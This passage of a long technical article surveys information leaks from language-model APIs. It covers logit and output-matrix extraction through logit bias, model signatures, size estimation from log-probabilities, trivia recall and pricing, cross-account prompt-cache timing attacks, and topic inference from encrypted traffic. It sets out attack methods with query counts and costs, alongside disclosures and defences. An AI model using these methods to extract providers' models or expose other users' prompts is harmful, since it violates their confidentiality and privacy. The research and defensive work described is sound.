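The LoRA row is still a conjecture, since Finlayson and colleagues had no efficient algorithm for detecting such a change. They also suggest using the signature to catch companies that sell an open-weight model in breach of its licence. A match would be strong evidence even if the company used its own prompt to disguise the model. But a mismatch would prove little, because even slight fine-tuning of the output matrix changes the subspace. Other methods can recognise a model from its text alone.

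A match doesn't prove where an output came from if somebody has a reason to fake it. To forge an output of the four-token model, a forger can pick any values for the first two logits and calculate the rest. For a real model, the forger recovers the subspace through the API and then moves another model's outputs into it.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a test that is much harder to cheat. Nearly all current language models normalise the internal vector just before the output matrix, setting its length to a fixed value, so all such vectors lie on a sphere. The weights that follow stretch, rotate and shift the sphere into an ellipsoid, which the paper calls an ellipse.

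If the four-token model normalised its internal vectors to length 1, its first two logits would also have to satisfy $z_1^2 + z_2^2 = 1$. The vector $(0.6, 0.8, 1.4, 0.4)$ satisfies this equation, while $(1, 2, 3, 0)$ satisfies only the two linear rules. The researchers tested the idea on four open-weight models: Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss. They also moved each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces, as a forger would. The true source's outputs were still several orders of magnitude closer to its ellipse than any other model's outputs were.

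A forger would first have to find the ellipse. Its equation has $d(d+3)/2$ unknown coefficients, where $d$ is the model's width, and each output gives one constraint on them. A width of 2 therefore requires five outputs, and a width of 4,096 requires about 8.4 million. If the API reveals a few log-probabilities at a time, each output takes many queries, so the total cost grows slightly faster than the cube of the width. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, the cost would have been $16 million.

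The forger would then have to solve the equations. With the best known method, this takes time proportional to $d^6$, so doubling the width $d$ multiplies the time by 64. The team accurately recovered the ellipse of a model of width 64. From timings at widths up to 256, they estimated that solving the equations for a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors, though they warn against relying much on the exact number.

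This protection is weaker than a cipher's, where the attacker's work grows exponentially with the length of the key. Nobody has proved that a forger needs the whole ellipse, and someone could find a faster algorithm. A forger could also save genuine outputs and splice them into a conversation that never took place. Finlayson and colleagues suggest detecting this by reconstructing the preceding text from each set of probabilities and checking whether it fits the conversation.

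They compare the ellipse to the secret key that two parties share to authenticate messages. The law could require every provider to deposit its ellipse with a trusted third party. Then, if a user sued over a harmful reply and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the reply's log-probabilities against the ellipse. It wouldn't need the prompt or the rest of the model, but someone would need to have saved the log-probabilities for at least $d$ tokens, more than the handful that APIs usually show.

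### Defences and their costs

Providers can stop the reconstruction of logits by removing logit bias, and Anthropic was never exposed because it had never offered the feature. But customers use logit bias to keep unwanted words out of a reply or to restrict the model to a fixed set of answers. OpenAI's help page, for example, shows how to make a model avoid the word "pot" in a sentence about soup. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would still let customers block words but not make them more or less likely.

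A milder measure is to keep both features but prevent customers from combining them. The team estimates that this makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Providers could also add noise to the logits, but that makes the probabilities less useful to everyone.

Providers could also limit the number of biased queries per prompt, so that nobody collects $d$ logits for any one prompt. But to enforce the limit against someone with many accounts, a provider would have to keep a joint record of all its customers' queries, which is a privacy risk. Instead of setting a fixed limit, providers could use software that looks for suspicious patterns of queries, but attackers have often evaded such detectors.

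Changing the model itself is more expensive. The leak exists because the internal vector is shorter than the list of logits. A designer could widen the vector beyond the size of the vocabulary, apply a non-linear step, and then compute the logits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the output matrix alone would have more than 10 billion weights. Finlayson and colleagues mention other designs that avoid the bottleneck, but a provider would have to train a new model to use one.

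A provider can more easily disguise the model's width by adding extra columns to the output matrix and feeding them random noise, weak enough to leave the answers practically unchanged but strong enough to look like real dimensions. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 wide this way. An outsider who didn't know about the added columns would measure the wrong width.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

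Carlini and colleagues thought of the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that commercial APIs offered everything it needed. They warned the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The team reports that both companies limited queries that combine logit bias with log-probabilities.

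In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer worked out that a bias still affected which token the model picked but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. The developer had been giving a few tokens a bias of 100 so that only those tokens would appear in the list of top log-probabilities, which is a handy way to score a fixed set of answers. The attack used the same method to get rare tokens into the list, so OpenAI couldn't block the attack without also blocking this use.

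Since then, log-probabilities themselves have become scarcer. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked why the newer models, unlike Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not return them. The reply was that the change was intentional and that the Gemini 3 series no longer returns them. The settings that Google's documentation still describes for Vertex AI therefore work only with older models. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a customer who used the model as a classifier reported that the feature had worked until that day and then produced an error. Google's reply gave no reason. The change may have had nothing to do with this attack, since log-probabilities also help competitors who want to train a copy.

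### What logit bias still reveals

The text-only search, which takes 3.7 queries per logit, remains possible in principle on the OpenAI models that still accept logit bias, if an outsider can set the bias freely. Measuring a width of 4,096 this way would take about 62 million queries, provided that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Ellis and colleagues have since estimated widths without using logit bias.

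Logit bias can reveal the overall level of the logits, which log-probabilities hide. For example, if two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 in one model and 29.875 and 27.875 in another, and all the other logits also differ by 0.125, both models give the same log-probabilities. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, find the level by exploiting the way computers round. In the common 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two.

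The outsider adds 2 to the first token and about 4.0000014 to the second. With exact arithmetic, the second token would win narrowly in both models. But in the first model the sums are at 32, where the gap between representable numbers doubles, so rounding removes the difference and the tokens tie. The first token then wins if the server's rule for ties favours it. In the other model, the sums are just below 32, where the gap is small enough to preserve the difference, and the second token wins.

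Chen and Gong recovered exact logits from text alone using a chosen series of such queries. On their own servers, running three widely used programs for serving language models, they succeeded in all 384 attempts with a small Qwen model, averaging 119 queries per attempt. They also recovered the complete output matrix of a toy model with 512 tokens and a width of 64, up to the usual unknown matrix $G$. This included the part common to all rows, which log-probabilities can't reveal.

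The toy model took about 14,300 queries per prompt, nearly all of them for the ordinary differences between logits. At the same rate per token, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 would take around 11 billion queries in total. The method also works only if repeating a prompt gives exactly the same logits. In the team's tests, changing how many requests the server processed together altered the last digits of the logits. Commercial servers constantly vary this number, so the attack would probably fail on many of them. Providers can also prevent it with little extra computation by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias.

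### A flaw or a means of accountability

The two 2024 teams agreed on the mathematics but not on what providers should do. Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a security flaw. They saw no immediate practical harm in an attacker recovering one layer, but nobody had previously extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer, and they worried that later attacks would go further. They concluded that a minor API feature can determine whether an attack is possible, so providers should design APIs with security in mind.

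Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers might prefer to keep the leak as a feature. Knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor build a better model, they wrote, while the signature lets customers detect unannounced changes. They conceded that cheap access to full outputs helps people who copy models or recover hidden prompts, but said that these attacks were already possible and that their methods only made them more efficient.

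Nothing published since 2024 has used the output matrix to recover the rest of a production model, which supports Finlayson and colleagues on the direct harm. Their answer about copying is less convincing, because the cost of obtaining full outputs is one of the obstacles to copying, and by their own figures using the subspace reduces that cost by a factor of 25 or more. A provider can reasonably object to this saving even if it doesn't mind anyone knowing the model's width.

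The case for accountability also has a practical weakness, because customers can check the signature only while the provider returns enough log-probabilities. A provider that wanted to swap models unnoticed could stop returning them. A legal duty to deposit the ellipse, as in the 2025 proposal, would therefore need to be combined with a duty to return log-probabilities. GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 3 models don't return them.

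## Estimating a model's size when the API reveals little

Providers have restricted the combination of features that the 2024 attacks relied on. Outsiders now have to estimate a model's size from weaker evidence: the log-probabilities of the tokens it generates, the obscure facts it can recall, or its price and speed.

The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its total number of parameters or the number it uses for each token. Each layer in such a model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen 3 30B-A3B, for example, has 30.5 billion parameters in total but uses 3.4 billion for each token. Recall of facts depends more on the total and speed depends more on the active parameters, so an estimate based on recall can differ from one based on speed without either being wrong.

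### Width from one log-probability per token

Ellis and colleagues designed their method, NightVision, for an API that returns only the log-probability of each token the model generates. Like the 2024 attacks, it estimates the model's width by counting the independent directions in a table of log-probabilities, with a row for each prompt and a column for each token. The table needs at least as many rows and columns as the width, because a table with 1,000 columns can't contain more than 1,000 independent directions. An outsider could fill in any cell using logit bias, but without it has to resend the same prompt until the model happens to pick each token.

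Most prompts are useless for this, since the model would pick the same few tokens nearly every time. The team used prompts of five random characters from sets such as Braille, Hebrew and emoji, which make the next token hard to predict. A search program changed these prompts one character at a time and kept the ones whose most likely token had the lowest probability. Setting the temperature to 2 flattened the probabilities further. For one such prompt, the hundred most likely tokens together had 68% of the probability at the normal temperature and 14% at temperature 2.

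The tokens that appear at least once under every prompt form the common set. Suppose prompts 1 and 3 each produced tokens A, B, C and D, prompt 2 produced A, B and D, and prompt 4 produced only A. The common set is then just A, but dropping prompt 4 and then token C leaves a complete table of three prompts and three tokens. NightVision does the same on a large scale, repeatedly dropping the prompt or token with the largest share of missing entries until none are missing.

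The rarest tokens make this slow. If all $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely, then after $N$ samples from each of $D$ prompts, the average number of tokens in the common set would be

$$|V| \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{|V|}\right)^N\right)^D$$

If all tokens were equally likely, with a vocabulary of 50,000 and the team's 20,000 prompts, $N$ would have to reach about 450,000 before the set contained 4,096 tokens. Real probabilities are uneven, which raises the required $N$, while dropping awkward prompts lowers it. The team took up to a million samples per prompt.

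Reading the width from the finished table is also harder than it was in 2024, because the singular values decline gradually instead of dropping sharply at the true width. The team squares the singular values and takes the arctangent of each result, which pushes large values close together and leaves small ones almost unchanged. Squared values of 1,000 and 100 become 1.570 and 1.561, while 0.01 stays at 0.01. The transformed values form a plateau followed by a descent. An algorithm finds a range containing the start of the descent, picks the sharpest bend within it, and rounds up to a multiple of 128, since designers nearly always choose such widths.

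For OLMo 3 7B, an open-weight model with a width of 4,096, the bracket ran from 3,585 to 4,730, and the unrounded estimate was only a few units off. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same width, the bracket ran from 1,655 to 3,077, below the true value. Even a million samples per prompt were too few to reveal all the directions, and in that case the method gives only a lower limit on the width.

### Depth and parameter count from response time

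A model reads the whole prompt before it writes its first token. In each layer, attention compares the tokens of the prompt with one another, so doubling the prompt's length quadruples this work. NightVision uses the relation

$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

where $T$ is the response time, $L$ the number of layers, $\ell$ the length of the prompt in tokens and $d$ the width. The constant $\beta$ depends on the hardware and software, and $\alpha$ is a fixed overhead. An outsider finds both by timing open-weight models whose depth and width are public.

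Suppose one of these models has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and the hidden model's response time grows twice as fast with $\ell^2$ as that model's does. Then the hidden model's layer count times its width, $L \times d$, is twice $32 \times 4{,}096$, or 262,144. If its estimated width is 5,120, it has about 51 layers.

The relation holds only for long prompts, because the layers also do work that grows with $\ell$ instead of $\ell^2$. By the team's rule of thumb, the attention work exceeds this other work at about 16,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. Two of IBM's Granite models accept only 4,096 tokens, and the method did badly on both.

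The step to a parameter count assumes that the hidden model resembles Meta's Llama models. A layer of Llama 3 8B has about $13d^2$ weights, and the matrices at the model's input and output have $|V|d$ each, so

$$P \approx 2|V|d + 13Ld^2$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, with a vocabulary of 128,256, this gives the correct 8.03 billion parameters. For a hidden model with the same vocabulary, 51 layers and a width of 5,120, it gives 18.7 billion. An error in the width affects the count less than the $d^2$ suggests, because overestimating the width means underestimating the depth. If the true width were 4,096, the true depth would be 64 and the true count 15.0 billion, so a width 25% too large would make the count about 25% too large.

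The number 13 is a bigger problem because it depends on the width of the feed-forward blocks and on details of the attention layers. In their tests, Ellis and colleagues looked up each model's true proportions where they could, but nobody can do that for a hidden model. For a mixture of experts, the default of 13 can be badly wrong. Applied to Qwen 3 30B-A3B, it gives 3.2 billion parameters, which is close to the active count but about a tenth of the total.

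### NightVision's accuracy and cost

The team tested NightVision on 32 open-weight models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. Its width estimates were off by 23% on average. They were exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12, but off by 49% to 64% in the hardest cases. When the team supplied the true width, depth and parameter count estimates had average errors of up to about 53% for models above 3 billion parameters. With estimated widths, the average errors for models of 4 to 30 billion parameters were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. For models below 3 billion parameters, estimates of depth and parameter count were often off by more than 100%.

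The 2024 attack was cheaper and more accurate. NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens just to estimate the width to within 30%. The median was about $4 \times 10^{11}$ tokens per model, or $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. About three quarters of those tokens come from a system prompt of around 31 tokens that the team counted in every request, so a discount on repeated input would lower the cost. But the outsider would still need to send about ten billion requests, which takes almost four months at a thousand per second. The timing stage needs only 10 million tokens, or $10 at the same price.

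Ellis and colleagues ran all their tests on their own servers and did not measure any proprietary model. They timed one request at a time, whereas a commercial service handles many customers' requests together. They showed that the timing relation transfers from one type of chip to another, with errors of about 50%. But their correction requires reference models running on the same platform as the hidden one, and a provider of closed models may not host any. The width stage also requires log-probabilities, which some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, do not return.

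### Size from obscure facts

An outsider who sees only a model's text output can estimate its size by testing its recall of facts. Reasoning ability is a poor guide to size because developers keep finding ways to make small models reason better. But the year Eliot, Maine, was founded can't be worked out by reasoning. Unless the date is stored in the model's weights, the answer is a guess. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses recall of such facts to measure model size.

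Specifying one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits of information. Li cites experiments which found that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with a billion parameters can store at most about 220 million such dates, even if it stores nothing else.

This limit alone isn't enough to estimate a model's size, since the answers to Li's 1,400 questions would fit into a few thousand parameters. The method also assumes that developers train on similar web text and that larger models retain facts that appear in it less often. A developer who trained a model on the questions would invalidate the test, though Li says a new set takes only a few hours of computing.

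Li used six reference models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven tiers of 200. Li assigned each question to the tier of the smallest reference model that answered it correctly. If a larger model got it wrong, Li dropped the question as probably ambiguous.

| Tier | Smallest reference model that answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | What is the capital of Norway? |
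| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | In what year was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | In what year was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1 trillion parameters) | In what year was the town of Eliot in Maine founded? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | In what year was Universitas Imelda Medan founded? |
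| 7 | None | In what country is the mountain Tadekho Hill? |

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions. Most of these are easy, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't memorized. For the harder tiers, Li took 557 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 from records of computer scientists. The questions about computer scientists ask for a researcher's field and one example of their work. The remaining 97 were mostly written by hand.

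In the first version, from April 2026, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point. A model's overall score was the average of its seven tier scores. Li tested 89 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the size. Li then used the line to estimate a closed model's size from its score. GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, which gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

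### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The 9.7 trillion figure spread quickly online. Researchers Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan reran Li's code and found that it replaced every negative tier score with zero, although Li had written in the paper that these scores could fall below zero.

Setting a floor of zero on tier scores changes the results because small models tend to guess when they don't know the answer. A model with tier scores of 1, 0.9, 0.5, −0.2, −0.6, −0.8 and −0.9 averages about −0.01 without the floor and 0.34 with it. Large models have fewer negative scores, so the floor raises the lower end of the line more than the upper end and makes the line flatter. On a flatter line, the same rise in score corresponds to a larger increase in size.

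Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, including 86 about researchers who share a name with someone else. Removing the floor and these questions lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They had little confidence in their own figure either, and saw the drop as evidence that the estimates depend too heavily on the scoring method.

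Li accepted the criticism and explained that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, without any review. Li then tried different combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, and the resulting estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li conceded that "no single point estimate is honest" and that the method could not yet reliably measure the size of closed models.

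The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, so tier scores can't be negative and the floor makes no difference. With a cleaned set of questions and 93 open-weight models, the line is

$$A = 0.159 \log_{10} N + 0.242$$

where $A$ is the score and $N$ the number of parameters in billions. GPT-5.5 now scores 82.6%, which gives 4.7 trillion parameters and an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, a factor of 3.2 either way.

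The band is wide because doubling a model's size raises its score by only 4.8 points, and other differences between models, such as how often they refuse to answer, can easily outweigh that. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Their overall scores were 51.1% and 72.6%, which correspond to 49 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters on Li's line. Li attributes most of the gap to the newer model's refusals, and treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower limits.

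Dropping the penalty is sensible because it leaves fewer settings to adjust, but it favours models that guess. With a penalty of two points per wrong answer and the floor restored, the estimate for GPT-4.1 falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion parameters, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion, making it the larger of the two. Both scoring rules fit the open-weight models about equally well, so the calibration data don't show which is right.

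GPT-5.5 also lies beyond the range of the calibration. The largest open-weight model used for calibration, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and very few others reach a trillion. Above that size, Li extrapolates with little data to check the result, and warns that the true uncertainty is greater than the stated interval.

The basic relationship between size and knowledge held up despite the dispute. When Li predicted the size of each open-weight model from a line fitted to the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the predictions were within a factor of three. Every check that Sturgeon and Chan ran also supported the finding that newer models know no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. If newer models did know more, the method would overestimate their size. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rise by about two points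 a month among models of the same size, so that test is useless for measuring size.

Li also found that a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge depends more on its total parameters than on its active ones, though the critics thought the figures exaggerated the difference. The questions can also help identify related models, which tend to give the same wrong answers.

### Size from price and speed

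An older approach starts from the cost of running a model. To generate a token, the chips must read from memory all the weights that the token uses. Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters of one byte each and runs on eight chips that together read 40 trillion bytes per second. Reading the weights once takes 5 milliseconds, so a customer gets at most 200 tokens per second. At $3 an hour each, the eight chips cost $24 an hour. If they serve one customer, they produce 720,000 tokens an hour, which cost $33 per million. If they generate a token for each of 32 customers every time they read the weights, the cost falls to about $1 per million. A model twice as large would run at half the speed and cost twice as much.

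This sketch leaves out the time for arithmetic and for communication between chips. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) includes both, and varies the number of chips and the number of requests they process together to find the highest speed a provider can reach at each cost per token. An analyst can then work backwards from a provider's price and speed to the model sizes that would make them possible.

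Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* applies this reasoning to GPT-4o, a former OpenAI flagship. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens per second at $10 per million tokens. Epoch AI assumed that Nvidia's H200 chips cost $3 an hour and calculated how fast and cheaply they could run GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, and smaller versions of it. It estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

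The estimate depends on facts about the provider that outsiders rarely know. Running a model with 400 billion parameters stored at half a byte each requires reading the same amount of data as running one with 200 billion stored at a full byte each. The model may also be larger than estimated if the provider uses faster chips than the analyst assumes, or smaller if much of the price is profit.

Price alone is an especially rough guide to a model's size. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, found that larger models tend to cost more per input token. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025) reports that different providers' prices for the same model often vary by a factor of 10. It also estimates that many proprietary models sell at a substantial mark-up. A mixture-of-experts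 model tends to be priced like an ordinary model whose size is between its active and total parameter counts, usually nearer the total. Speed is a useful second clue because customers can measure it themselves and it doesn't include a profit margin.

### What precision each estimate supports

| Evidence | What the outsider has to assume | Cost at $1 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities and response times | A Llama-like design, and reference models on comparable servers | About $400,000 |
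| Obscure facts | Training data and willingness to answer similar to those of open-weight models | 42 cents, at 300 tokens per question |
| Price and speed | The provider's chips, number format, requests handled together and profit margin | Almost nothing |

These estimates can disagree badly. Thompson, who publishes a table of model sizes, quotes an estimate by Erdil of around 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's o1, with the warning that it "could easily be off by a factor of 2". Li's first version estimated o1 at 3.5 trillion, with a lower limit of 1.2 trillion. The scoring floor had inflated Li's figure. Sturgeon and Chan's corrections cut the estimate for GPT-5, which had a score similar to o1's, by a factor of three. A similar cut would still leave o1 above a trillion, so at least one of the stated ranges is probably too narrow.

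NightVision can estimate the width of many open-weight models to within about 25%, and the parameter count of the larger ones to within a factor of two or three, but nobody has shown that it is this accurate on a commercial service. Testing a model's knowledge of obscure facts gives an estimate to within a factor of about three up to roughly a trillion parameters, and a less precise one above that. This is enough to distinguish a model of 100 billion parameters from one of a trillion, but not to rank GPT-5.5 against Claude Fable 5, which Li estimates at 4.7 and 3.5 trillion. An estimate from price and speed together may be accurate to within a factor of two if the analyst is right about the hardware and the profit margin, but one from price alone is probably not accurate even to within a factor of three.

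## What response times and message sizes reveal

NightVision uses response times to estimate how many layers a model has. Response times can also reveal what other customers have recently sent, because providers save computing time by reusing work from one request in later ones. Someone who can watch the network, even without an account, can infer the subject of a conversation, and sometimes which model is answering, from the sizes and timing of encrypted messages.

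### Prompt caching

Nearly all chat models are decoder-only transformers, in which a token's internal vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. The computation for a prompt's first thousand tokens is therefore the same whatever follows them. With prompt caching, the provider stores the results for a while and reuses them when another prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, so the reply starts sooner. If all customers share one cache, a fast reply can show that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

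*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested which providers shared cached prompts between accounts. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% but a different ending and measured the time to the first token. It also timed new prompts for comparison. The team collected 250 measurements of each kind, in random order. Without a shared cache, both sets come from the same distribution, however noisy the network is.

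The statistical test compares the share of replies that have arrived in each set over time and measures the largest gap between them. If 70% of one set and 30% of the other have arrived after half a second, the gap at that moment is 40 percentage points. The team accepted only results that chance would produce less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 replies per set, that requires a gap of nearly 30 points. To see who shared the cache, they ran the test within a single user's account, then between two users in one organisation, and then between unrelated customers.

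In September and October 2024, researchers used response times to test 17 providers for prompt caching, at a cost of less than $9 per test. They found that eight cached prompts, and that seven of those shared a cache among all customers for at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared caches only within an organisation. This matched their documentation, which is good evidence that the test works. A negative result is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's API reported that it had used its cache but the researchers found no difference in its response times.

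Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

From the same test, Gu and colleagues concluded that text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI feature encoder, is a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI had never disclosed. The encoder answered faster when two texts shared only their opening. The embedding still changed with the ending, so the service wasn't simply returning a stored answer. This suggests that it reused its computation for the opening. Many encoders couldn't do that, because they let every token draw on later ones, so a new ending changes the computation for the whole text. The conclusion depends on the encoder being a transformer of some kind, which is a fairly safe assumption. Private caches don't prevent this leak, because customers can run the test on their own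 prompts.

Checking whether someone has sent a known text is much easier than reading an unknown one. Gu and colleagues couldn't reliably detect a single additional cached token, and one wrong guess makes every later guess useless. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the first attempt caches the guess.

### Resellers that merge their customers

By late 2025, the larger risk came from intermediaries. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found no cache sharing between accounts when requests went directly to OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks, but sharing reappeared with all three when requests went through OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models. OpenRouter forwarded its customers' requests under its own credentials, so each provider treated those customers as one large customer. The effect was strong at Groq and slight at OpenAI, where 4.8% of requests hit another account's cache.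 Cache isolation returned for customers who gave OpenRouter their own provider keys.

Timing is often unnecessary here, because many APIs report how many input tokens came from the cache so that customers can check their discount. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used these counts to examine 28 of OpenRouter's most used model listings and found cache reads between accounts for 12 of them, which carried 33.7% of the token volume. Only one listing was clearly negative, and the rest were inconclusive or untested.

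A reseller can't easily fix this alone. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and Anthropic by workspace, with at most 100 workspaces per organisation, so a reseller with thousands of customers has to make some of them share a cache.

On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues also recovered text they had planted in their own second account. Recovering eight words, each chosen from four known options, took 258 requests. With 2,048 options per word, the same method would need 98,370. This falls far short of reading a stranger's prompt, but it goes further than Gu and colleagues did. Reporting the counts in larger blocks makes recovery harder. With blocks of eight tokens, the number of positions Sun and colleagues could identify in a simulated test fell from 192 to 16 or 17.

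### Why hiding a cache hit is difficult

Private caches stop the leak between customers, but they also lose the savings from reusing text common to different customers' prompts. Gu and colleagues expected this loss to be small because strangers rarely send prompts with the same long opening, but that is less true now that people use coding agents. Sun and colleagues examined 17 public openings used by Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all were longer than 1,024 tokens. They propose sharing the cache for such public text and separating customers where the private text begins. In their model, this costs 1.7% to 2.5% more than full sharing.

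Providers could instead share everything in the cache and delay fast replies until they take as long as slow ones. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, show that this doesn't work, because a server that finishes one request early also starts the next one early. On their test server, reusing 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests waiting behind the cached one finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker can look for the time saved in those other requests, even if the provider completely hides it in the reply that used the cache.

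In tests with the server at up to half its capacity, an attacker would answer "cached" at least 98 percentage points more often for texts in the cache than for texts outside it, provided the texts had 256 tokens or more. A "cached" answer can still be unreliable when few of the texts tried are in the cache. If one in a thousand is, the reported error bounds guarantee only a 14% chance that the answer is right.

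Random delays help only if they are long. To cut the attacker's advantage to 10 points, the server had to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the attack. Selective sharing can also leak information. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) observes that the leak's strength depends on the length of the shared text, the model's size, the load and the hardware. Its defence allows the first reuse of another customer's text, then marks that text to limit later reuse. Sun and Xiao detected the first reuse almost every time and found that the marks leaked information too.

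Sun and Xiao also prove that customers can benefit from other people's cached text only through something they can observe, such as a faster reply or a lower bill, and that an attacker can observe the same thing. If nothing leaks, only the provider can benefit from the savings. They therefore recommend a private cache for each group of users who trust one another.

*Mirage* (2026) reports a much better compromise on a small Qwen model. Latency for honest users was 476 milliseconds when every cache hit was slowed down and 44 milliseconds with the default setting. The attacker succeeded about 12% of the time in both cases, no better than guessing. But if any of that speed comes from text that other accounts sent, Sun and Xiao's proof implies that some signal remains, and an attack that *Mirage* didn't test might find it.

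### The subject of an encrypted conversation

Encryption hides a message's contents but not its length, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed overhead. Chat services usually stream a reply, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. With one token per message, the reply "The capital of France is Paris." is sent as messages whose contents are 3, 8, 3, 7, 3, 6 and 1 characters long, counting spaces. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi can record the size of each encrypted message and the time between messages.

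Researchers showed in 2024 that an eavesdropper could infer the length of each token and often reconstruct the reply, according to Microsoft's 2025 announcement of its *Whisper Leak* study. In that study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) attempted the more limited task of detecting whether a conversation is about a particular subject, in this case the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help, sent each 100 times to 28 commercially hosted models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from message sizes and timing alone, and tested them on wordings not used in training.

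Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the subject, and recall is the share of conversations about the subject that the classifier flags. The area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and guessing would score a little under 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. It scored 82% to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71% to 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

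Real traffic contains far fewer conversations about any one subject, so McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to one relevant conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the relevant conversations without a false alarm. These perfect scores are uncertain because the test was too small to establish an error rate below one in 10,000. For OpenAI's o1-mini, projected precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, and one false alarm among the roughly 2,300 unrelated test questions would produce that drop. The study shows that the subject of a conversation leaks, but not that mass surveillance of this kind would be accurate.

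Another leak comes from speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Predictable text passes the check in longer runs, so the number of tokens sent at once depends on the text's content. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstract of a study in which eavesdroppers tried to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. At a temperature of 0.3, they were right more than 75% of the time with all four drafting methods tested. At temperature 1, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, compared with 2% for guessing. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) points out that the leak comes through message sizes as well as elapsed time, so evening out the delays wouldn't be enough to stop it.

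### Recognising a model by its rhythm

The gaps between tokens also depend on the model. Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Have Rhythm*, gave the same prompts to 16 small open-weight models running on the same graphics card. The average gap ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for a Llama model with a billion parameters to 9.9 for a Gemma model with 9 billion. Models of similar size still differed in how regular their gaps were. The gaps were about ten times as long on an ordinary processor, so they depend on the hardware as well as the model.

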